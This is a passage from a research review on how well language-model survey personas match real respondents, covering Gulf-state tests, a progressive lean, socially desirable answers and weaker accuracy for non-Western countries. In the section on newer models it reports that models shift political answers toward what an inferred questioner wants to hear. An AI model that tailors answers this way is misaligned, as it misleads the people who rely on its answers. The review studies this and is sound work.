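Shrestha and colleagues found that GPT-4 prompts with only basic traits, such as age, gender and employment status, worked as well as prompts with more information, and sometimes better.

Other tests in the region suggest that a lack of personal detail was not the main problem in the Gulf, although other changes to the prompt might still help. Hanna-Amodio and colleagues had Falcon turn each person's data into a short written portrait before answering as that person. On a scale where 1 means that the human and simulated distributions are identical, the portraits scored 0.730 and the plain list of traits 0.734. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, compared 300 Americans and 300 Egyptians with personas from GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4 on whether they approved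 of 20 proposed policies. Adding details such as political ideology, job satisfaction and trust in government had little effect, and the personas matched Egyptians considerably less well than Americans.

### A follow-up in three Gulf states

A later preprint, *Synthetic Policymaking*, added Qatar to the two Gulf states and asked about concrete policies, some in force and some proposed. It tested several models, including GPT-4o, the newer GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The prompts ranged from a generic description of the country to detailed profiles. The study also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable answers.

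The personas closely matched people in the direction of their judgments and their ranking of the policies. GPT-4o consistently did best, especially at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, so newer models were not better at this task. Generic prompts also predicted policy support well, in line with the earlier result. But every model's answers varied less than people's did.

This is encouraging for a ministry that wants to know which of ten proposals is the most popular, but less useful for estimating how much opposition a proposal would meet. If 60% of people and 95% of personas support a policy, the two groups agree on the direction, but the persona results leave out most of the opponents. A good match in direction and order also doesn't show which way the personas lean. Because all three countries are in the Gulf, we can't tell from the study whether the models would have done better in the United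 States.

### Who took part and who paid

*Beyond WEIRD* compares WEIRD and non-WEIRD populations using only the United States and two rich neighbors, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. GPT-4 might model the United States better than any other country, in which case its personas could also be less accurate for Italy or Norway. Testing this would require a second WEIRD country.

Part of the reversal on sustainability in the Gulf may come from who answered the survey. Strategy& notes that popular recruitment platforms underrepresent the region's diverse groups and that specialized agencies charge more, but does not explain how it recruited its own participants. If they were more concerned about the environment than the general population, personas that matched the population would seem too unsupportive. The UAE sample is also hard to interpret because about 90% of residents are expatriates, from over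 200 countries, according to Hanna-Amodio and colleagues. A representative sample of residents would be mostly foreigners, so we could learn little from it about how well GPT-4 can represent Emiratis.

The Ideation Center funded the whole study and employs most of its authors. Strategy& advises governments in the region and could benefit from a cheaper way to test policies, which may explain some of the report's optimism about pilot studies. However, the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, had a co-author from the London School of Economics, and reported its least favorable results for the consultancy's own market. The UAE government's test raises a similar issue, because the Behavioral Science Group ran it with AI71 as a showcase for that company's platform.

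## Do persona answers lean progressive?

In tests on Americans, personas err toward progressive answers more often than toward conservative ones, but the lean varies widely. It is largest when a language model invents the personas as well as answering for them, and on some questions it disappears or reverses. Much of the evidence comes from models other than GPT-4, including earlier GPT models, later and smaller variants of GPT-4, and open models from other companies.

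### Which Americans early models resembled

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all older than GPT-4, with the American public. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and scored how closely each model's answers matched those of 60 groups. The score for each question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two answer distributions and N is the number of answer options, so identical distributions score 1.

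Without a persona, models with only pre-training gave answers closest to those of moderate or conservative people with low incomes. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. One of these models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. Real liberals disagree with one another far more. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

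Santurkar and colleagues then asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Asian Americans. They described the group in three different ways and kept whichever worked best for each question, which made the results more favorable to the models. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to the group's, by a similar amount for every group, so each model still matched the same groups badly as it had without a persona.

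The lean also depended on the topic. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were liberal on most subjects, were closest to conservatives on religion.

### When a model writes the personas too

Researchers often take personas from real survey respondents, but a company without such data may ask a language model to invent them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million American personas and six open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5. None was a GPT model. The personas came in four types, with increasing amounts of model-written detail:

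| Type | What the description contains | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state | Census data |
| Objective table | The same traits plus income, education, occupation and similar facts | The model fills in a form, mostly from fixed categories |
| Subjective table | All of the above plus ideology, party, religion, personality scores, lifestyle and quirks | The model fills in a longer form, partly in its own words |
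| Descriptive | A life story built around the census traits | The model writes freely |

Li and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of census traits for each state and asked the resulting personas to choose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered as them, those based only on census traits came closest to the real result of the 2024 election. Each addition of model-written detail shifted the results toward the Democrats, and with descriptive personas Harris won every state. The same shift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. It also appeared despite an instruction to avoid "overly politically correct views" that didn't fit the persona.

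The drift extended beyond elections. As the descriptions grew, more personas chose a $35,000 car with low emissions over a $25,000 car with higher ones, rated the liberal arts as a more valuable college major than science and engineering, and preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers wrote these questions themselves and had no human answers to compare the personas' answers with, so the results show that answers shifted between types of persona but not which type was right.

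Li and colleagues did have human answers for 500 of the Pew questions. The type of persona affected how well the simulated answers matched the real ones, more on some topics than on others. But they scored the match with the Wasserstein distance, which does not show whether an error is progressive or conservative. The election results are therefore their best evidence of a progressive skew.

One possible reason for the drift is that the models wrote about unusually happy people. The descriptions became more positive as they grew longer, according to software that rates the emotional tone of text. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in the life stories, while words about hardship were absent. Li and colleagues think this helps explain the skewed answers, which is plausible, but they did not test it by rewriting the same personas in a neutral tone.

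### Bias in writing and bias in answering

Survey results can lean progressive because too many of the personas are progressive, even if the model correctly predicts how each kind of person would answer. Suppose that a state's voters are 45% Democrats and 55% Republicans, and that 95% of each group votes for its own party. The Democrats then get 45.5% of the vote. If one model writes the personas and makes 65% of them Democrats, and a second model correctly has 95% of each group vote for its own party, the Democrats get 63.5%. The 18-point error comes entirely from the first model's mix of personas.

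The census-only personas help separate the two problems because they contain no model-written text. Any error in their votes comes from how the model answers, or from the fact that age, sex, race and state can't fully predict a vote. The extra error in the longer descriptions comes from the text the model wrote. Li and colleagues also had each model answer as personas written by the other models and found the same general pattern, so the drift did not require the same model to write the personas and answer as them.

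They found that one model, the Chinese Yi-34B, erred in the opposite direction. In a simulation of the 2020 election, it leaned substantially to the right even with census-only personas.

*Beyond WEIRD* matched each GPT-4 persona to a real participant, so the progressive lean of its American personas must have come mainly from how GPT-4 answered. A company that lets a model invent its customers and then answer for them risks bias in both the personas and the answers.

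### How personality scores change a persona's politics

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-4o and four other models write personas. Each prompt contained answers to a 24-question personality test but no demographic traits, and the model had to invent a person who fit the answers, including the person's politics, gender, race and religion. The researchers did this for 826 sets of answers, then changed the answers to produce the highest possible score for neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood) or psychoticism (a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior).

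The table gives the percentages of progressive and conservative personas, in that order. Most of the others were centrists, except at maximum psychoticism, where most had some other political label.

| Model | Original scores | Maximum neuroticism | Maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6 / 0.1 | 48.1 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5 / 0.0 | 18.6 / 0.0 | 38.7 / 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.7 / 0.6 | 20.8 / 0.0 | 75.7 / 0.0 |
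| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.4 / 32.6 | 82.4 / 15.4 | 98.7 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 / 42.9 | 50.4 / 42.2 | 69.9 / 0.0 |

With the original scores, GPT-4o generated about one conservative in every 826 personas. Llama 3.1 70B generated slightly more conservatives than progressives, so not every model leaned progressive. But when the psychoticism score was set to its maximum, none of the five models generated any conservatives.

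The personas' identities also changed. The LGBTQ+ share of GPT-4o's personas rose from 30% with the original scores to 94% at maximum psychoticism, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share rose from 3% to 99%. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to being LGBTQ+, and they warn that the association could portray a minority as disordered. Personas can therefore lean progressive politically and still rest on a demeaning stereotype. Llama 3.2 3B instead made every persona a white heterosexual man at all three settings.

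These percentages do not measure signed bias, because the study had no data on real people's politics to compare them with. GPT-4o had also produced the original test answers, in an earlier study, while playing people with an average age of about 19, who might well be more progressive than the general population. Some research links both neuroticism and psychoticism to liberal views, so part of the shift may be realistic, but the complete absence of conservatives is much harder to justify.

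### Studies that found little or no lean

Several studies of personas with fixed traits found no clear progressive skew. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3's errors on American elections went in both directions. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee 2024) asked ChatGPT to play different personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but the ratings varied too little.

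*ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 personas with Americans in the World Values Survey. On a scale from making incomes more equal (1) to giving greater rewards for individual effort (10), the personas averaged 5.83 and the people 4.94, so the personas were almost a point more conservative. On whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility, the personas were more progressive, but only by 0.14 points.

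The results on gender were also mixed. The personas were more likely than people to think that men make better political leaders and business executives, but less likely to think that children suffer when their mother works. They seemed much more progressive on whether it causes problems if a woman earns more than her husband, but this difference, the largest, is doubtful because their average was 4.05 on what Zhou and colleagues describe as a four-point scale. The researchers also tried GPT-4, which did about as well as GPT-3.5 or worse, with many missing answers.

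Zhou and colleagues also cite a follow-up to Argyle's work in which GPT-3.5's accuracy in predicting votes fell from over 90% to just over 60% when the prompt left out party and ideology. A model is less likely to make answers too left-wing if the prompt says the person is a conservative Republican. This may be one reason personas based on survey respondents show a smaller lean than those a model invents.

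### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The polling firm Verasight has run some of the most detailed tests of personas on current American politics. It sells human surveys and so has a stake in the results, but it has published its prompts and reported successes as well as failures.

In the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) built personas from the ideology, party and other details of 1,500 American adults. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, was the most accurate OpenAI model tested. Its personas leaned modestly to the left, giving Donald Trump 39% approval and 60% disapproval, compared with 42% and 55% among the real respondents.

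The errors within groups were larger and partly offset each other. The model overestimated disapproval of Trump among Black respondents (85% compared with 70%) but underestimated it among people in the "other" race category (40% compared with 60%). It also overestimated approval among people aged 30 to 44 (47% compared with 37%).

Morris also asked about a newer issue, whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes:

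| Answer | People | GPT-4o-mini personas |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The personas reversed the result. The missing "don't know" answers do not fully explain the reversal, because only 39% of the people with an opinion wanted to limit the rules. The error isn't clearly progressive, since views on zoning don't divide neatly between left and right. The model may have favored the proposal that the question described at greater length.

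Newer models and more information did not reliably make persona answers more accurate. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) found that the best setup for predicting which party people would vote for in Congress came within one percentage point of the real result, but the same setup was the worst at predicting Trump's approval. On whether to deport undocumented immigrants or give them legal status, a GPT-5 setup that included people's voting records and views on tariffs still missed by 11.3 points.

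For Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the firm built the strongest system it could. It took 1,000 people from census records, used statistical models to predict their party, ideology and past vote from about 15,000 Verasight interviews, and asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer. The average error on 16 questions was 6.6 points, but it varied widely:

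| Question | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Government-run health insurance | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 |

The system did best on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer and pollsters have already published thousands of results. GPT-5.4 could not have learned about the strike on Venezuela, which happened after its training.

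Only the results by party show a direction. Republican personas were not conservative enough and Democratic personas were not liberal enough, so the skew was not consistently progressive. Part of this may come from the personas, because Morris and colleagues predicted each person's party, ideology and vote with separate models. Some Republican personas could therefore have had a liberal ideology before GPT-5.4 was given them.

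Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models on a large American election survey. They also found that accuracy varied widely between models, was weak for subgroups and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to estimate the views of the whole electorate, without personas. The models consistently overestimated Harris's favorability, but overestimated Trump's in some cases and underestimated it in others.

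### Has the lean shrunk in newer models?

On standard political questionnaires, newer models still lean left when they answer without a persona. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. On the Political Compass Test, which they scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored almost the same, and both fell between −1.10 and −1.18, as did Claude. On the 293 Pew questions that most divided the parties, all six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans at least 75% of the time.

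When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats on 500 partisan questions fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose less, to 85–93%. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean comes from models fitting their answers to what an imagined academic or pollster would want to hear.

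A persona prompt describes the person answering rather than the person asking. But it also looks like a survey, so a model might make the same assumption about who wants the answers. GPT-4o was the only one of the six models that stayed left of center on the Political Compass Test when a conservative was asking, so this effect may be weaker in GPT-4o than in its successors.

Developers' own measurements are more encouraging, but they concern ordinary conversations rather than survey personas. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of the earlier models GPT-4o and o3. The test used about 500 questions with different political slants, and GPT-5 itself graded the replies. The score combines several faults, such as giving personal opinions, covering only one side and refusing to answer, so the progressive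 lean may not have shrunk by the same amount.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares replies to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%. A Claude model did the main grading, though a check with GPT-5 as the grader gave broadly similar results. The scores do not measure which side a model favors, and a model that writes equally good essays for both parties could still misjudge how a Republican would answer a survey.

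The type of question matters for newer models too. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine leading models, without personas, to vote on 48 Swiss referendums. The models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire agreed most with left-wing parties, but their referendum votes agreed most with centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether these were progressive or conservative.

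The evidence that personas have improved is weak. In the first Verasight test, GPT-5 was less accurate than GPT-4o-mini with the same kind of prompt. The later GPT-5.4 system cut the average error on Trump's approval from about 4 points to 2.1, but it also used different personas, far more data about people's politics and a different way of eliciting answers. Any of these changes could have produced the gain, and answers within groups can still lean even when the absolute error is smaller.

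## Do personas give the answers that make a respondent look good?

Many progressive answers also make a respondent seem tolerant, generous or well informed, so socially desirable responding (choosing the answer that looks good over the accurate one) could explain some of the gap between personas and people. GPT-4 clearly shifts toward flattering answers on personality tests, but the evidence for its survey personas is mixed, and some answers that seem boastful have other explanations.

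### How researchers detect it in people

Survey respondents can make themselves look good by exaggerating good behavior, hiding bad behavior or adopting mainstream opinions. Psychologists distinguish between self-deception, where people believe their own flattering answers, and impression management, where they adjust their answers for an audience.

Researchers usually can't check whether an answer is true, so they test for flattering answers indirectly. One method is to ask about behavior that is almost too good to be true. *Exploring Social Desirability Response Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a scale of 13 true-or-false statements, such as "I am always courteous, even to people who are disagreeable". Answering "true" to this statement scores a point, as does answering "false" to one about sometimes feeling resentful. Few people could honestly score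 13, so a high score suggests that a person's other answers may also be too flattering. However, the scale can't distinguish a boastful person from an unusually courteous one.

Another method is to give people the same questionnaire twice, asking them first to be honest and then to make the best possible impression. The difference shows how easily people can fake their answers to that questionnaire. Researchers can also promise anonymity or ask what other people would say. If the answers become less flattering, the original ones were probably distorted.

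### What the term can mean for a language model

A persona's answers have a socially desirable skew if they are more flattering than those of real people who match its description. This definition doesn't depend on motives, because a language model has no reputation to protect. Researchers can also test whether the answers become more flattering when the prompt suggests an evaluation.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, interpret a model's questionnaire scores as tendencies in its responses to standard prompts, without assuming any inner disposition. They compare socially desirable responding, which follows the norms of society, to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its individual user.

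One study gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 personas with known personalities, and asked them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, trying to impress shifted every model's answers toward the desirable end of all five personality traits, by amounts comparable to those seen when people are asked to fake. All 45 shifts were statistically significant. When the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

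This shows that models can produce flattering answers on request and that rating scales make this easy, but not that personas give flattering answers when the prompt asks for honesty. Okada and colleagues checked the answers to the honesty prompt by correlating them with the personalities in the descriptions, and a correlation can't reveal a uniform shift toward flattering answers.

### When desirable and progressive answers differ

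A socially desirable answer can differ from a progressive one. A man in a devout town may exaggerate how often he goes to church to look good, and he may lose his neighbors' respect if he gives the progressive answer and defends the right to divorce. But many survey questions can't separate the two. On the earlier question about wife-beating, for example, "never justified" is both desirable and progressive.

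Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured how closely the two overlap. They put ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies to 5,441 personas, using GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models. On nine questions, they labeled one end of the range of answers as socially desirable. They then calculated a signed desirability gap:

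D = (S_personas − S_people) / Z.

For questions with unordered options, S is the share choosing the desirable answer and Z is 1. For ordered scales, S is the mean answer, with higher values more desirable, and Z is the length of the scale. A positive D means the personas' answers are more desirable than people's.

The average gap was +0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and was also positive for both Llama models. But the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so progressive skew could explain most of the gap.

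Two of the questions divided left-wing and right-wing respondents only weakly, which makes them better tests of a desirability effect separate from politics. On the question about drug addiction, GPT-4.1-mini's gap was +0.30, one of its largest. On whether it is better or worse for a man to work while a woman looks after the home, the gap was −0.05, so the personas were slightly less likely than people to give the desirable answer. Only the drug addiction question supports such an effect.

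The labels are also debatable. Chapala and colleagues intended them to reflect social pressure across the whole population, but an answer that people approve of in a liberal city may be unpopular in a conservative one.

### GPT-4 on a personality test

The clearest evidence about GPT-4 comes from a study without personas. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave several models a 100-item Big Five personality test, with answers from 1 to 5. The number of questions in each prompt varied from 1 to 20, and each batch started a new session, so the model could not see its answers to earlier batches. People generally consider it desirable to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four traits.

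| Trait | GPT-4, 1 question per prompt | GPT-4, 20 questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

All five scores moved in the desirable direction, by an average of about 0.8 points or 1.2 human standard deviations. If a trait follows a bell curve, a shift that large would move an average person above about 88% of the population. The shift persisted when the researchers paraphrased the questions, changed their order or varied the temperature.

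Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred that they were taking a personality test. Given five random questions from the test, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified it as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. But recognizing the test doesn't fully explain the size of the shift. When the number of questions per prompt increased from 1 to 10, GPT-4's scores moved by 0.71 points, but those of the two Claude 3 models moved by only 0.22 and 0.41.

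Larger batches could also make answers more desirable without GPT-4 recognizing the test, because a model generates its answers in sequence and one flattering answer may make the next more likely. A further experiment avoided this problem by telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Even with one question per prompt, this made its answers more desirable by about as much as giving it five questions at once.

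Salecha and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was simply agreeing with the statements. They reverse-coded every item so that agreement meant less of the trait. For example, agreeing with "I am not organized" lowers the conscientiousness score. The average shift toward the desirable end fell from 0.81 points to 0.38 (from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations). Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because on most traits it would now have pushed the scores in the undesirable direction.

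With all the items worded positively, the shift was 0.76 points. If desirability and agreement simply add together, we can estimate the effect of desirability by averaging the two versions, because the effects of agreement cancel:

(0.76 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.57 points.

Desirability would then account for about three quarters of the shift on the positively worded test. The estimate is rough because the reversed items contained negations, which a model may process differently.

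These results don't directly show how GPT-4 answers as a persona. Describing a person as anxious and disorganized might limit the shift, or GPT-4 might still answer as someone calmer and tidier than the description. Persona surveys also often put one question in each prompt, the condition in which GPT-4's answers were least flattering. Putting 20 questions in one prompt saves money but may make the personas' answers more flattering.

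### GPT-4 personas and the commitment statement

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 1,778 personas based on respondents to the 2022 Gallup World Poll in Hong Kong, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The persona descriptions included each respondent's age, education, income and satisfaction with local roads, schools and air quality.

Each persona answered the questions with and without a commitment statement, which asked whether the participant was willing to read carefully and answer as well as possible. Such a statement can make people pay more attention, but it can also make them worry about how they come across. Lee and colleagues predicted that it would raise the personas' scores on two measures:

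| Measure | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability index (0 to 13) | 4.60 | 5.49 |
| Civic engagement (0 to 3) | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The second measure, civic engagement, records whether the persona had given money to charity, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month. Lee and colleagues call the result mixed because the statement raised the desirability index but lowered civic engagement. A respondent trying to look good should have claimed more good deeds. The two scores were also uncorrelated across personas (0.02).

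The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have reproduced a distinction people make. People can interpret "always courteous" generously, but claiming a donation they never made is a lie, and a reminder to answer carefully might discourage it. This explanation is possible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it. Both changes were also small, at about 0.3 and 0.15 standard deviations, and an extra sentence in a prompt can change a model's answers for unrelated reasons.

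Older and better-educated personas had higher desirability scores, as people with these traits do in human studies. However, the commitment statement had a larger effect on older personas, while earlier research on people found a larger effect among the better educated.

Even with the statement, the personas gave the desirable answer to only 42% of the items on the index. Without human answers to the same items, we can't tell whether this is too high. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers about civic engagement with human ones and found that GPT-4 sometimes made people look worse. Most personas said they had helped a stranger but had not given to charity or volunteered, which explains why the average was close to 1. GPT-4 therefore underestimated donations, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom.

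Chapala and colleagues tried an introduction that asked for sincere answers and promised not to judge them. Survey researchers use such introductions to reduce the pressure to look good, but this one increased GPT-4.1-mini's average absolute desirability gap by 0.065, from a baseline of 0.198. The introduction may have drawn attention to being judged, though they did not test this explanation.

### Personas that know too much about finance

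Looking knowledgeable is also socially desirable, but a model can answer correctly simply because it learned the answer in training. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) built personas from people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model they could run locally, because the data agreement ruled out cloud models such as GPT-4.

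One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% annual interest. The correct answer is €2,420 (2,000 × 1.1²). Personas with only seven demographic traits got it right almost every time. About 58% of their answers would have had to change to match the human answers, which implies that only about 42% of the people were right. Adding roughly 175 of each person's other survey answers reduced that share to 37%. These personas made more mistakes, including the common one of ignoring compounding, but they still answered correctly more often than the people did. A question about inflation produced the same pattern.

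On a question about financial risk, the demographic personas also rarely answered "don't know" or refused to respond, and the more detailed personas never did.

Desirability, agreement and excess knowledge would affect a set of questions about interest in different ways. Suppose that a persona represents someone who doesn't understand compound interest:

| Explanation | "I understand compound interest" | "Compound interest confuses me" | Calculation |
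|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Agrees | Disagrees | Wrong, unless the model's knowledge leaks through |
| Agreement | Agrees | Agrees | Wrong, unless the model's knowledge leaks through |
| Excess knowledge | Disagrees, if the persona is otherwise accurate | Agrees, if the persona is otherwise accurate | Right |

Excess knowledge best explains the correct calculations, since a respondent who wants to look good still has to know that the answer is €2,420. Garzón and colleagues attribute this knowledge to training that rewards accurate and truthful answers. This may also partly explain why GPT-4 overestimated Americans' financial literacy in *Beyond WEIRD*.

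The missing "don't know" answers are harder to explain. The model may simply be able to solve a calculation question, but Verasight's personas also never answered "don't know" to an opinion question about zoning. The model might avoid answers that admit ignorance, or it might just favor definite answers.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) tested personas that supposedly knew nothing about the items they rated. It paired each real item with a similar-looking invented one that none of the models claimed to recognize. Someone who knew nothing about either should rate them about the same. But across 145,560 ratings, personas rated real items with favorable facts behind them 0.32 points higher than the invented ones, even when the prompt said the persona was ignorant. Both items gave the persona the same opportunity to look good, so the difference is better evidence that the model's knowledge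 leaked into the ratings than that personas give socially desirable answers.

### Personas that like too much music

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, found that personas claim to like too many kinds of music. They built personas from 9,249 Americans who had taken part in a 2012 survey on the arts, then asked whether each persona liked to listen to 17 genres. Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while GPT-4.1 personas liked 46%. Personas from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also liked too many. The errors varied greatly by genre:

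| Genre | People who like it | GPT-4.1 personas that like it |
|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% |
| Country | 44% | 77% |
| Classical | 28% | 56% |
| Gospel | 26% | 86% |
| Folk | 19% | 82% |
| Hip-hop | 19% | 18% |
| Latin | 18% | 12% |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% |
| Opera | 10% | 5% |

The personas overstated the popularity of country and gospel but understated that of Latin music and reggae, which isn't an obviously progressive pattern. They liked classical music twice as often as people did but opera only about half as often, so their answers didn't consistently favor music that makes a respondent seem cultured. GPT-4.1 also wasn't just giving the most common human answer for each genre, since a persona that did so would like only classic rock, or 6% of the genres.

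Ma and colleagues suggest that post-training may make models too ready to agree. This fits the high average, because answering "yes" to every question meant liking the genre. But a tendency to say yes would not make reggae and opera less popular.

Other research also gives little support to a general tendency to agree. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine older models for five known human biases, including the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. No model reproduced all five. The Llama 2 models trained on human preferences were generally less affected by biased wording than the versions with only pre-training. The researchers also tried GPT-4 but had great difficulty getting valid answers.

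Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o, different versions of the same questions about legal texts, without personas. When the English questions offered two neutral options, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394. It answered "yes" only 1,249 times when asked whether the first option was correct, and 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed. Both counts are far lower than agreement bias would predict.

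Braun concludes that in English the models favor the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. For GPT-4o, a tendency to reject the statement fits the counts better. When Braun asked whether it disagreed with the first option, GPT-4o answered "yes" 1,918 times, but it chose the second option only 1,265 times in the neutral version. Neither pattern was consistent in German or Polish. Questions about contracts also may not predict how a persona answers questions about music.

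The music personas also exaggerated differences between groups. After accounting for traits such as age, income and education, white respondents were 12 percentage points more likely than others to like bluegrass. Among the personas, the difference was about 50 points across all three models. Stereotypes about each group's tastes would explain such a large gap, but a tendency to agree or to give answers that look good would not.

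## Are non-WEIRD populations misrepresented more, and in which direction?

Language models usually represent poorer countries, and countries culturally distant from the United States, less accurately than rich Western ones. But only some of the errors skew progressive. Personas from the same country can be too liberal about divorce and too harsh about fraud. Some of the largest errors concern groups within a country.

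### How accuracy varies between countries

The early evidence came from a model answering without a persona. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT World Values Survey questions 1,000 times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 variables, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

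For each country, Atari and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the average human answers and GPT's. They compared these correlations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the countries. The more distant the country, the worse the match (r = −0.70), so distance accounted for about half of the variation in how well GPT matched. National wealth predicted the match even better (r = 0.85). The two are hard to separate because countries culturally close to the United States tend to be rich.

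These correlations don't show the direction of the errors, and they describe GPT's default answers. In another test, which is more relevant to personas, Atari and colleagues asked GPT how "an average person" might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. GPT may therefore describe a Western person when a prompt asks for an average one.

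Naming the country helps only a little. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, asked GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 WVS questions about social values, first as an average person in an unnamed country and then as an average person in each of 64 countries and territories. They chose this older model because GPT-4 refused more often and tended to put extreme probabilities on single answers. Naming the country brought the answers slightly closer to those of its people. The answers still matched people in rich countries and Western countries better than people elsewhere, though by a smaller margin.

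Qi, Papyshev and colleagues also measured each part of the WEIRD label separately:

| Part of the label | How they measured it | Effect on the distance from human answers, with the other parts held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Yes or no, from a published classification | −0.32 |
| Educated | Average years of schooling | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Industrialized | United Nations index of industrial performance | 0.01 (not significant) |
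| Rich | National income per person | −0.47 |
| Democratic | Freedom House rating of political rights | −0.13 (not significant) |

A negative number means a closer match. The researchers conclude that wealth matters most, but the two largest effects use different units. The wealth figure is for one standard deviation of income. The researchers coded Western countries as 1 and all others as −1, so the full gap between them is twice the figure shown, or 0.64. It is safer to conclude that wealth and being Western both matter, and that comparing Americans with Japanese or South Koreans would miss much of the problem, since the model also did fairly well for rich East Asian societies.

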